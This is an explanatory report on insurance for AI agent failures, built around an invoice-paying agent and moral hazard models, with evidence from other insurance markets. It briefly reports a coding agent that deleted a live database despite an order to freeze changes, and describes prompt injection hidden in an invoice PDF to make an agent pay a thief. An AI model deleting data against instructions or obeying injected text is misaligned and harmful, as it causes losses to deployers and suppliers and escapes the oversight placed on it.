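# Insurance for AI Agent Failures: Effects on Deployers' Care and on Attackers

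## What insurance for AI agents covers, and the two worries about it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or editing files, with little human review of each step. Insurance for AI agents pays for the losses those actions cause. The main buyer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. Developers of AI models and companies that build agents on them also need cover. But the law and commercial contracts tend to make the deployer bear the losses, so most of the debate about this insurance concerns deployers.

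Policies that name AI as a risk were rare before 2025. At the end of 2026, specialist insurers sell them in a small market, while many large insurers are preparing clauses that exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Some scholars want to make AI insurance compulsory. Such insurance raises two plausible worries. A deployer that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, and a criminal who expects an insurer to pay may pick insured victims or demand more from them. How far either worry holds for AI agents depends on the details of the cover.

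### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a wholesaler that buys goods from many suppliers might use an AI agent to check and pay invoices, work its accounts department used to do. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, compares each one with the purchase order, and either queries the bill or approves it and instructs the bank to pay. A clerk occasionally glances at a summary. The wholesaler licenses the agent from a software company, the agent builder, which rents the underlying model from a model developer.

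The agent can lose money by its own mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice or paying the wrong supplier because the names are similar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such errors from other deployments, including an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour, and a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database although its user had told it to freeze all changes.

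The agent can also lose money because an outsider deceives it. A thief may send a forged invoice with the thief's own bank details. The thief may also hide text in an ordinary PDF that the agent reads as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Trout and colleagues classify this as a security vulnerability rather than a reliability failure, but in practice the two can overlap. An agent that pays a forged invoice any clerk would have spotted has both made a mistake and been defrauded, and which description is used can affect which insurance policy applies.

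An AI agent is not a legal person in any jurisdiction, as the actuary Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, and the law attributes its acts to its owner. The wholesaler therefore bears the loss before any insurer gets involved. It may try to recover the money from the agent builder or the model developer, but its contracts may limit how much it can get. OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's liability at what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, and other model developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The developers do promise to indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but that promise doesn't cover a payment that went to a thief. The agent builder's contract may be more generous, though a small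 builder that rents its model on the same capped terms can hardly afford to take on more liability.

The supplier could also lose money. The wholesaler ordinarily still owes it for the goods, even if the first payment went to someone else, but the supplier can collect only if the wholesaler has the money. A deployer with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof, and other people bear some of its losses whether or not those losses are insured.

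### The terms of the contract

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses. For the wholesaler, these could be the money the agent sent to the thief, the trading days lost while the payment system was down, or a ransom. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed, such as a supplier whose confidential prices the agent emailed to a competitor. A single incident can cause both kinds of loss.

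Almost no policy pays the whole of a loss. The wholesaler pays a fixed amount of each loss, the deductible, and under a coinsurance clause it also pays a set percentage of what remains. The insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit, the most it will pay in total. A lower sublimit often applies to one kind of loss, such as fraudulent transfers. The wholesaler bears anything above the limit. Insurance therefore doesn't change the incentive to prevent very small losses, such as a modest double payment, because they fall entirely within the deductible. It weakens the incentive to prevent mid-sized losses, while the wholesaler still bears part of very large ones.

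This weakening is called moral hazard: the policyholder has less reason to prevent or limit losses because the insurer bears them. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler phones suppliers to confirm any change to their bank details. The calls cost wages and delay payments. Without insurance, the wholesaler would weigh that expense and delay against the full loss from a fraud, but with insurance it weighs them only against its deductible and coinsurance share, so it may stop the calls. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example when a finance director has to cut the budget.

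Third-party moral hazard occurs when insurance changes the behaviour of people outside the contract. For example, a criminal who has locked the wholesaler's payment records for ransom might find the insurance policy in the firm's files and set the demand a little below the policy's limit. The insurance has changed the criminal's demand without making the wholesaler less careful. Trout and colleagues, who use ransomware as their example when defining the term, expect insurers always to struggle to control or price the criminal misuse of AI.

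Adverse selection arises before the policy starts. If an insurer quotes one price to every firm with an invoice agent, a firm whose agent can pay any account gets a bargain, while a firm that restricts its agent to known suppliers pays too much. The careful firm may then decline to buy, leaving the insurer with the reckless one. Insurers guard against this through underwriting, in which they assess an applicant and decide whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms, but they currently have little information to work with. The CSIS study cites a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that insurers collect little data on AI use during underwriting and often cannot tell whether a client uses AI at all. Nevertheless, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in a survey that Trout and colleagues cite thought their policyholders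 managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

Adverse selection occurs when firms that are already risky buy insurance, whereas moral hazard occurs when firms become riskier because they are insured. The two are easy to confuse in data, since both produce insured firms with more losses than uninsured ones, but the difference matters a good deal for policy.

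### Which policy would pay the wholesaler

Most businesses hold several policies from insurers that did not have invoice agents in mind when they wrote them. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, observe that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, depending on how someone describes it. The insurer Chubb likewise warns in a guide that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once. This overlap can help the policyholder, but it can equally leave several insurers each thinking that another should pay.

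Most cyber insurance policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), so they would probably not cover the double payment. The wholesaler gave the agent access to the bank account on purpose, and there was no attacker. Professional liability insurance, which American insurers call errors and omissions (E&O), pays for mistakes in services that a firm provides to others, but the wholesaler was paying its own bills. If it sues the agent builder, the builder's technology E&O policy may pay, and that could be the only policy held by any firm involved that covers a simple mistake. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI, which could include income lost if the agent's failure halts deliveries.

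The forged invoice raises harder questions. Leung and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system. The thief sent an email but never logged in, and the agent did the damage with its own valid permissions. Even if a cyber insurer accepts that an incident took place, recovering the stolen money usually depends on the wording of a crime policy, which CSIS says most enterprises do not carry. Insurers wrote crime policies with deceived employees in mind, so it is unclear how they apply to agents. One commercial real estate firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to take out a special policy instead, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*. CSIS notes that cyber and E&O policies may also not cover an agent's acts at all if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

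General liability insurance, which almost every business has, matters least here. It pays for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel. A misdirected payment is none of these, but the wholesaler would need the policy if, say, the agent accused one supplier of fraud in a message to the others.

### Silent cover and the spread of exclusions

Silent cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The figure deserves some caution, because the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells policies that cover AI explicitly, and because exposure that insurers do not record is hard to measure. There is much less doubt that most of the exposure is silent,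 since brokers, lawyers and insurers all describe it that way.

Insurers have been here before. About twenty years ago they found that standard policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced, and they responded with exclusions and then with dedicated cyber products, as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, recounts. The same sequence has begun for AI and is moving faster. Its most visible step came in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out the three for general liability:

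| Form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as anything that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses". An invoice agent built on a language model meets that definition even if it never writes to anyone. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups systems that return text and wait with systems that plan and act, although the risks differ.

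Insurers have taken up the forms quickly. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that state-level records of generative AI exclusions rose from none in mid-2025 to 4,078 by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Each state is counted separately, so one insurer that files nationwide appears many times. More than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions, though Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cautions that not all of them have started using them, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

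Published approval rates conflict. CSIS, citing a report in The Information, says state regulators approved over 80% of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, puts the rate at just over 41%. Big I also reports that regulators refused fewer than 1%, so many of the remaining filings may have been awaiting a decision.

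The January forms, though, take very little away from the wholesaler, because they apply to general liability, which would not have replaced the stolen money anyway. Broader exclusions are more worrying. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed one for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and Leung and colleagues record that it reaches directors' and officers' liability, E&O and fiduciary policies. Under such wording, an insurer could contest a claim merely because someone alleges that AI played a part. In July 2026 ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that ISO was drafting exclusions aimed specifically at agents. Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly been clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, according to Claims Journal, though parts of the industry are still discussing targeted exclusions. One possible exclusion is for costly decisions that an agent makes while working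 as designed, which fairly describes the wholesaler's double payment.

### What the new products pay for

Affirmative cover names AI losses and states when the insurer pays for them. The table lists the main products, using descriptions from CSIS and from Leung and colleagues. The last column is inferred from those public descriptions, and the wording of an actual contract could change any of the answers.

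| Product | What it pays for | Published limit | If the wholesaler's agent pays a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla, AI liability (April 2025) | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies, regulatory violations | $25 million | Probably only if someone else brings a claim |
| AIUC, AI liability (July 2025) | Failures of AI agents; tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard | $50 million | Probably only if someone else brings a claim |
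| Munich Re, aiSure (2018) | A model's accuracy or error rate falling short of an agreed level | None found | Doubtful for a single fraud |
| Testudo (January 2026) | Litigation over a company's use of generative AI | None found | Only if someone sues |
| AXA XL, addition to a cyber policy (October 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | None found | No: it excludes users of another company's model |
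| Coalition, deepfake response (December 2025) | The cost of responding to a deepfake | None found | Not the stolen money itself |

The insurer CFC also added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and the San Francisco startup Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents and insure whatever risk is left, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

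These products fit the wholesaler badly. Most of them are liability policies or pay for a narrow technical shortfall, but the most obvious way for an invoice agent to lose money is a first-party loss, meaning a loss of the wholesaler's own funds. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products and exclusions. Of the positions they found in the public materials, a little over half affirmed coverage. They call that share an upper bound because they coded what insurers advertise, not the contract terms. No product in their survey affirmatively covers agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An invoice agent's job involves all three.

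Coverage limits are another constraint. Trout and colleagues judge the present limits to be ten to a hundred times too small for the largest corporate deployments, though $25 million may be ample for a wholesaler.

### Why it matters who has lost cover

When an insurer excludes AI from a deployer's policy, the deployer bears its own AI losses, so insurance cannot make it careless about them. In this narrow sense, the spread of exclusions prevents moral hazard. But it also harms the deployer's suppliers and customers, who go without compensation when the deployer cannot pay.

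With silent cover, a firm decides how much care to take based on what it believes its policy covers, which may differ from what the wording covers. Suppose the wholesaler stops making the telephone calls because it believes its cyber policy would replace a stolen payment. If the insurer later refuses the claim, the firm has neither the precaution nor the compensation. If the wholesaler instead wrongly assumes that it has no cover, it takes as much care as an uninsured firm but can still recover its loss. The mistaken belief in cover seems to be more common. The insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and many have lost cover without noticing. Her company sells risk evidence to underwriters, so she has an interest in saying this, but it fits the record of exclusions, which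 went from none to thousands within about a year.

Silent cover also prevents the premium from rewarding care. An insurer that does not know about the invoice agent cannot charge less to a firm that restricts it, so the price does not offset any moral hazard the cover creates.

### The two worries as claims that evidence could refute

The worry about deployers is that they take fewer precautions with insurance than they would have taken without it. For the wholesaler, an observer could check precautions such as the payment size above which a human must approve, the list of accounts the agent may pay, and the telephone call when bank details change. If these stay the same or become stricter after the firm buys cover, the claim is false for that firm. They might well become stricter, because the insurer can demand the telephone call as a condition of cover. People who hope that insurers will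 act as private regulators of AI need insurance to have a net regulatory effect, meaning a reduction in harm that remains after subtracting the moral hazard it creates.

Comparing insured with uninsured firms cannot show whether insurance makes deployers less careful, because of adverse selection: firms that expect more losses are more likely to buy cover. A fair test would follow the same firms before and after they buy insurance, or use a change in cover that the firms did not choose. It should also record how much work the agents do, since insured firms may use them more. About 60% of business leaders in one survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors. Once insured, a wholesaler might keep every precaution but give its agent more invoices to process. Its total losses would rise even though it took as much care over each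 payment. Advocates of insurance want it to encourage adoption, so they would accept some of that rise.

The worry about criminals is that attacks are more frequent, or cost more, when victims hold insurance. Frequency and cost need to be measured separately. A criminal who chooses insured victims must know or guess who they are before attacking, while one who only raises the demand can learn about the policy after breaking in.

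Tests of this claim can also produce a false negative. If criminals cannot tell insured firms from uninsured ones, but know that most firms have cover, they may raise their demands on everybody. A study comparing insured and uninsured victims would then find no effect, even though insurance had made both worse off. Besides comparing victims, researchers therefore also need to compare periods or countries with different amounts of cover. With silent cover, even a criminal who has read the wholesaler's policy may not know whether the insurer would pay.

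## Working out whether cover makes a deployer less careful

Whether insurance makes a deployer less careful depends on what the firm stood to lose without it. Insurance can weaken the strong reasons for care that a firm has when it would otherwise pay for every accident, but a firm that could never have paid had weak reasons even without insurance. Economists have a model that quantifies this difference.

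The model grew out of an argument about health insurance. In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that the best policy, if fairly priced, covers the whole loss. Youn (2026) explains in *The Contract That Changes the Patient* that Arrow had taken the size of the loss as fixed, whereas patients partly choose how much treatment they use. Mark Pauly raised this objection in 1968 in a short "Comment" that became one of the most influential articles in health economics, according to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, the legal economist Shavell (1979) then separately analysed insurers that can observe a customer's care and insurers that cannot. Most of what follows depends on which case applies.

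### The deployer's choice

Suppose a deployer spends *x* a year on precautions, and *p(x)* is the resulting chance of a loss of size *h*. More spending lowers the chance, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The firm's expected yearly cost is

*x + p(x)h*

and it does best to spend until one more dollar on precautions saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls this the efficient level of care.

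Now suppose an insurer covers part of the loss, leaving the firm with a share *s*, and charges a flat premium, one that doesn't depend on precautions. The premium then doesn't affect how much the firm spends on precautions, so the firm minimizes *x + s·p(x)h*. If the firm bears half the loss, an extra dollar of precaution is worth spending only if it prevents at least two dollars of expected loss.

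The formula covers how carefully a firm runs its agent but not how widely it uses the agent, and both affect the total harm. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant it ought not to build, and then also spend too little on the plant's safety. For the wholesaler, the level of activity means whether it uses an agent at all and, if so, how many invoices it hands to the agent.

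### The invoice case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose a thief could trick the wholesaler's agent into sending away $10 million that the firm owes its suppliers and would still owe afterwards. With no precautions, the chance of this theft is 5% a year. Basic care, a fixed list of accounts the agent may pay, costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Strong care adds a clerk who phones suppliers to confirm changes. It costs $180,000 a year in total and cuts the chance to 1%.

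The table gives the firm's yearly spending on care plus the expected loss it bears. It leaves out flat premiums because they don't affect the choice. "50% coinsurance" means the firm bears half the loss.

| Situation | No care | Basic care | Strong care | The firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay | $500,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 | Strong |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $100,000 | $180,000 | None |
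| 50% coinsurance, flat premium | $250,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 | Basic |
| 20% coinsurance, flat premium | $100,000 | $140,000 | $200,000 | None |
| Uninsured, with $2 million in assets | $100,000 | $140,000 | $200,000 | None |
| Full cover, premium based on verified care | $500,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 | Strong |

Full cover at a flat premium makes the loss five times as likely. An insurer that expects the wholesaler to take no care has to charge at least $500,000 a year to break even, but the wholesaler could manage the risk itself for $280,000. Only a firm that greatly fears large losses would buy this cover. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) give this as the reason competitive markets typically offer incomplete insurance when insurers cannot observe care.

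Under 50% coinsurance, the wholesaler keeps basic care and the break-even premium falls to $100,000. The firm's total expected cost is then $300,000, only $20,000 more than without insurance, and its worst loss falls from $10 million to $5 million. Many firms would pay $20,000 for that reduction. The insurance creates some moral hazard, since the clerk no longer phones anybody, but it may still be worth having.

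The wholesaler's care falls in steps as its cover grows. It takes strong care while it bears more than 80% of the loss, basic care between a third and 80%, and none below a third. Lowering its share from 34% to 33% therefore leads it to drop its list of approved accounts, which raises the chance of a loss from 2% to 5% and the break-even premium from $132,000 to $335,000. These numbers are invented, but Arnott and Stiglitz (1988) show more generally in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* that effort can jump when a policy's terms change slightly, and that it doesn't always move in the same direction.

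In this example every loss is the same size, so a deductible, a coinsurance clause and a policy limit affect the firm's care only through how many dollars of the loss they leave with it. If the wholesaler's policy had a sublimit of $250,000 for fraudulent transfers, the firm would still bear $9.75 million and would still take strong care. Anyone worried about moral hazard in AI policies should first compare the cover with the possible loss, because relatively small cover gives a firm little reason to be less careful.

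The model implies that an insurer unable to observe care should make its customer keep part of the loss. But Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, found that American physicians typically carried virtually complete cover. Danzon's explanation is that the insurer also defends the physician in court, and an insurer that pays only part of the damages has less reason to defend the case well. The same difficulty would arise if a supplier sued the wholesaler over leaked prices, but not if a thief took the wholesaler's money, because there would be no lawsuit to defend. Coinsurance should thus be easier to use in first-party cover for AI agents than in liability cover.

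### A firm that cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it has. For a firm with assets *y*, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, replaces the loss *h* with the smaller of *y* and *h*, so the firm minimises

*x + p(x) min(y, h)*.

Suppose the wholesaler's assets exceed its debts by only $2 million. It may still have $10 million in the bank just before it pays its suppliers, and the agent can send all of that to a thief. The wholesaler then loses its $2 million and its suppliers lose the other $8 million, so they are in effect insuring it without collecting a premium. The wholesaler's costs in the table are the same as those of a rich firm with 20% coinsurance, so it makes the same choice.

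It follows that insurance weakens care only relative to a baseline. In the invoice case, the baseline depends on the firm's assets:

| Assets | Uninsured | Full cover, flat premium | Full cover, verified care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | None | Strong |
| $5 million | Basic | None | Strong |
| $10 million or more | Strong | None | Strong |

Flat-premium cover does not make the $2 million firm less careful, because that firm took no care without it, and it ensures that the suppliers get paid. It raises the chance of a loss from 2% to 5% for the $5 million firm, and from 1% to 5% for the richest firm. Moral hazard is therefore greatest among well-capitalised deployers and almost absent among the least capitalised.

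If the insurer bases the premium on verified care and its checks are accurate, insurance can strengthen a deployer's incentive to be careful. When the $2 million firm is uninsured, strong care reduces its own expected loss by only $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000. With full cover, strong care reduces its premium by $400,000, because the insurer stands to lose more than the firm owns.

That firm won't buy the cover voluntarily, because it currently bears an expected cost of $100,000 and the best insured outcome would cost it $280,000, mostly to protect its suppliers. Shavell proved in 1986 that a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about average outcomes, never insures against a harm larger than its assets. A firm that dislikes risk may insure, but only if its assets exceed some critical level. A voluntary market therefore tends to miss the deployers whose care could improve most with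 insurance, which is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

Compulsory insurance can also reduce care because, as Shavell points out, paying the premium leaves a firm with less to lose. A wholesaler with $3.5 million would choose basic care if uninsured. If a rule makes it buy $6 million of cover at a flat premium of $300,000, a $10 million loss would still take everything it has, but that is now only $3.2 million. No care ($160,000) then becomes cheaper than basic care ($164,000), so the firm stops taking care. Spending on care also reduces what a poor firm has left to lose, which makes care slightly cheaper for it. In the invoice case, that effect is worth at most $2,000 a year and changes none of the choices in the table.

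The legal rule also affects how much care a firm takes. The wholesaler owes its suppliers however careful it was, as under strict liability. For other harms, it may owe damages only if it was negligent. Proper care then removes the liability entirely instead of making it less likely, and Shavell shows that this stronger incentive leads poorer firms to take care. If a court would treat strong care as the standard in the invoice case, a firm would need just over $4 million before it took that much care, compared with about $8 million under strict liability.

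### Which weak incentives insurance can correct

Insolvency is only one reason a firm's baseline care may be too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a longer list and builds a framework around it. Trout works for the AI insurance company AIUC, which would benefit if policymakers adopted the framework's conclusions. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the research predates the job and that AIUC did not fund it.

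The framework starts from an ideal world in which uninsured, well-informed firms pay for all the harm that the law assigns to them. An insurer cannot improve these firms' care, so insurance can only make it worse. Trout then adds, in order, the distortions that make real firms depart from this ideal, the moral hazard that insurance creates, and the insurer's efforts to reduce losses. Insurance has a net regulatory effect if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. The size of the original distortions therefore limits how much good insurance can do.

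Some of the distortions fit easily into the invoice model. Suppose the wholesaler is rich but overconfident, and believes each chance of loss is a fifth of what it really is. It will then take no care, just as if it had only $2 million. A premium based on the insurer's own estimates corrects this, because it charges the firm for its actual risk. But overconfident firms are also less inclined to buy insurance, as Trout acknowledges.

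An expected bailout works in the same way. If a firm thinks the government will cover 80% of the losses from a disaster, it will plan only for the other 20%. Nobody would rescue a wholesaler, but a government might well rescue a payments network that half the country's shops depend on. A premium makes such a firm pay in advance for some of what it would otherwise leave to taxpayers, but not all of it, since governments also help through emergency services and cheap loans.

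A race for market share is harder to correct. Suppose the agent builder bears the $10 million risk and has the same precautions available, but every dollar it spends on safety could have earned two dollars by winning customers from rivals. Basic care then effectively costs it $200,000 and strong care $360,000. Its total expected costs are $500,000 with no care, $400,000 with basic care and $460,000 with strong care, so it chooses basic care even though it could pay for any accident. Full cover with a perfectly accurate premium leaves those totals unchanged. Trout notes more generally that fair premiums alone don't correct this distortion. The insurer would have to refuse cover to builders without strong care, or pay for safety research itself. It has some reason to do so, because it doesn't mind which of the builders it insures wins the race.

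Trout applies the framework to the developers of the most advanced models and concludes that insolvency is not their main problem. The largest have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while commercial insurers could cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company. Competition, underfunded safety research and overconfidence matter more, in Trout's view, although many smaller developers could plausibly go bankrupt. That conclusion doesn't apply to deployers in general, because they range from global banks to family firms. For a small deployer whose agent controls other people's money, insolvency may be the largest distortion.

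### When insurers make the effort

When a deployer's baseline care is weak, its insurer has room to prevent losses, but the insurer's willingness to act depends on money. An inspection costs about the same whether the policy is large or small, so insurers do far more to prevent losses at big corporate clients. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of the attention.

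In the invoice case, the $2 million wholesaler has the most room for improvement, but it would be one of thousands of small customers, each paying too little to justify a visit from an engineer. The insurer would probably offer them a standard form and a flat price, which in the model is the worst combination for care. Cheap automated checks might change that.

Competition can also discourage insurers from teaching customers to run agents safely, because a rival may offer those customers a lower price the next year. Trout expects better results from specialist insurers, from markets with few insurers, and especially from mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. Trout's proposed mandate for AI developers therefore favours a single mutual. Clear and stable liability law helps, because an insurer that cannot predict what courts will award cannot tell which precautions are worth paying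 for. Claims also need to arrive reasonably soon. If a loss surfaces ten years after the careless act, the higher premium falls on the wrong managers and perhaps the wrong company.

Even a crude premium can restrain how much firms use their agents. This can stop harmful uses, but also some that could have been made safe. Trout argues that insurers who cannot measure care can still charge by company size or scale of deployment, so more activity costs more. Suppose an invoice agent saves the $2 million wholesaler $400,000 a year. Uninsured, the firm uses the agent without care because it expects to bear only $100,000 of the $500,000 expected harm. A compulsory policy at a flat $500,000 would make it give up the agent. That is better than the uninsured outcome, where the expected harm exceeds the savings, but worse than verified care, under which the firm would keep the agent at a total cost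 of $280,000.

Trout deliberately does not quantify any of these effects, so the framework is a list of things to check and cannot show whether a given policy helps or harms on balance. Two people could agree with every part of it and still disagree about AI insurance because only one of them expects insurers to inspect their customers.

### Where the model breaks down

The model counts only money that the firm would lose and the insurer would replace. Real firms also lose customers, management time and reputation, which no policy fully covers, and these losses preserve some care. If the fully insured wholesaler expected a fraud to cost it more than $3.3 million in lost business, it would take basic care even at a flat premium, and above $8 million it would take strong care. Those are large sums for a fraud whose victims the insurer promptly repays. Less lost business is needed when the firm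 also bears part of the loss. Under 20% coinsurance, which leaves it to bear $2 million, another $1.4 million of lost business is enough to bring back basic care.

The owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets, as the economists Evans and Gilpatric note in work that Trout reports. If the $2 million wholesaler expects future profits worth $7 million today, it has $9 million at stake. Without insurance, it will choose strong care, as a rich firm would, even though its balance sheet makes it look judgment-proof. Full cover at a flat premium would remove its reason for care, because the policy would save the company after a fraud. By contrast, a firm already close to failure through poor sales may take even less care than its few assets would suggest, because spending on precautions brings it nearer to bankruptcy.

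Firms also do not always minimise their costs, because the managers who make the decisions often move on after a few years. A finance director who stays for three years and spends nothing on precautions has about an 86% chance of leaving before any fraud occurs. Strong care over the same period would cost the department $540,000 and produce nothing visible. Without insurance, this firm would probably take no care, even if it could afford the loss ten times over. If the premium depends on verified care, skipping $180,000 of precautions adds $400,000 to that year's insurance bill, which gives the director a reason to take them. Underwriters may face a similar temptation to favour the short term. Trout mentions a suggestion that they have an incentive to underprice slow-developing risks, because doing so wins business now and leaves the losses to their successors.

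Courts don't make deployers pay for all the harm that outsiders suffer. Suppliers may never discover that the wholesaler's agent leaked their confidential prices, or may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose the attack that steals the $10 million also does another $10 million of damage that the wholesaler doesn't pay for, and that having a person approve every payment would cost $250,000 a year, replace the other precautions and cut the chance of an attack to 0.5%. If the wholesaler counts only the harm it pays for, it prefers strong care, which comes to $280,000, against $300,000 for human approval. When all the harm is counted, human approval is better, at $350,000 against $380,000. Insurance doesn't change the wholesaler's preference, because the insurer doesn't pay for the extra damage either and so has no reason to reward a precaution that prevents it.

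In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) ask whether victims' reluctance to sue affects prevention in the same way as insolvency. In the invoice model, the answer depends on the precaution. A firm that pays for only one loss in five chooses the same level of care, out of the three available, as a firm with $2 million. But the two firms would benefit differently from a cap on payments that halved the loss to $5 million. The $2 million firm would gain nothing, since either loss would bankrupt it, while the other firm's expected bill for each incident would fall from $2 million to $1 million. An insurer that requires payment caps would therefore change the $2 million firm's precautions more.

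Liability insurance can even widen the gap between what a firm pays and the harm it does. An insurer can reduce its claims by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove, and it will prefer whichever is cheaper. Trout considers this the most severe failure of regulation by insurance. Some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing findings with the policyholder, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. The wholesaler might then never learn how the thief fooled its agent, and would leave the weakness in place. Trout recommends disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault, which leave less for lawyers to hide or dispute.

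## Checking whether insurers have made policyholders safer

The invoice model's main prediction is that a solvent firm becomes less careful when it buys insurance whose price ignores its precautions, but stays careful when the insurer verifies those precautions and charges accordingly. AI agents have too short a claims history to test this, so researchers have to look at older kinds of insurance. Economists have measured how insurance affected car drivers, factories and gas stations, and cyber insurers have spent more than two decades covering a risk much closer to that of an invoice agent.

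### Cars, factories and fuel tanks

Twenty-two American states required drivers to carry insurance by 1975, and 45 did by 1997. Because the states acted in different years, Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, could estimate the effect of making people buy insurance they would otherwise have gone without. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. The result held after adjusting for miles driven, so the newly insured seem to have driven worse, not just further. Some evidently drove carelessly even though insurance couldn't protect them from being hurt or killed in a crash.

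The figure is rough. At 2% per percentage point, the laws should have raised deaths by nearly 5%, but Cohen and Dehejia found no consistent effect of the laws themselves. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, drove more carefully, which offset part of the increase. Their estimate also lost statistical significance when they used only the years close to each law's introduction. Evidence from a different reform is similar. Some states adopted no-fault systems, which limit the right to sue the driver who caused an accident, and this raised deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 a year across the country.

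The car result does not fit well with the model of judgment-proof firms. Cohen and Dehejia point out that people who skip car insurance often do so because they own little. Under the model, such people already take little care, so insurance should not reduce it much. Perhaps many of these drivers owned enough to have a reason to be careful, or feared a lawsuit more than their assets warranted. Either way, insurance might make even a thinly capitalised deployer less careful.

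Studies of pollution insurance in China have reached conflicting results. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared places where environmental liability insurance policies arrived at different times. It found that firms put less effort into treating polluted water once the insurance came in, though the drop was smaller where the authorities supervised strictly. *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (Cassidy, Wu and Zhang) studied Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit board manufacturers to buy cover. Those manufacturers' violations of environmental rules fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%, relative to other industries and a neighbouring city.

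Only about half of the Shenzhen firms obeyed the mandate, but violations fell among the uninsured ones too, perhaps because they expected insurers eventually to base premiums on each firm's record. The insured firms still had about 0.09 more violations a year than the uninsured ones, and Cassidy and colleagues found suggestive evidence that moral hazard was the reason. So the mandate may have reduced violations overall, while the insurance itself offset part of that reduction. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who measured effort rather than violations, because a factory can spend less on water treatment and still stay within the rules.

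Underground fuel tanks are a better example of pricing that rewards care. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered the clean-up for a fee, typically $100 per tank per year, whatever the tank's age or condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money and closed to new claims, so from July 1995 station owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to its neighbours, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up.

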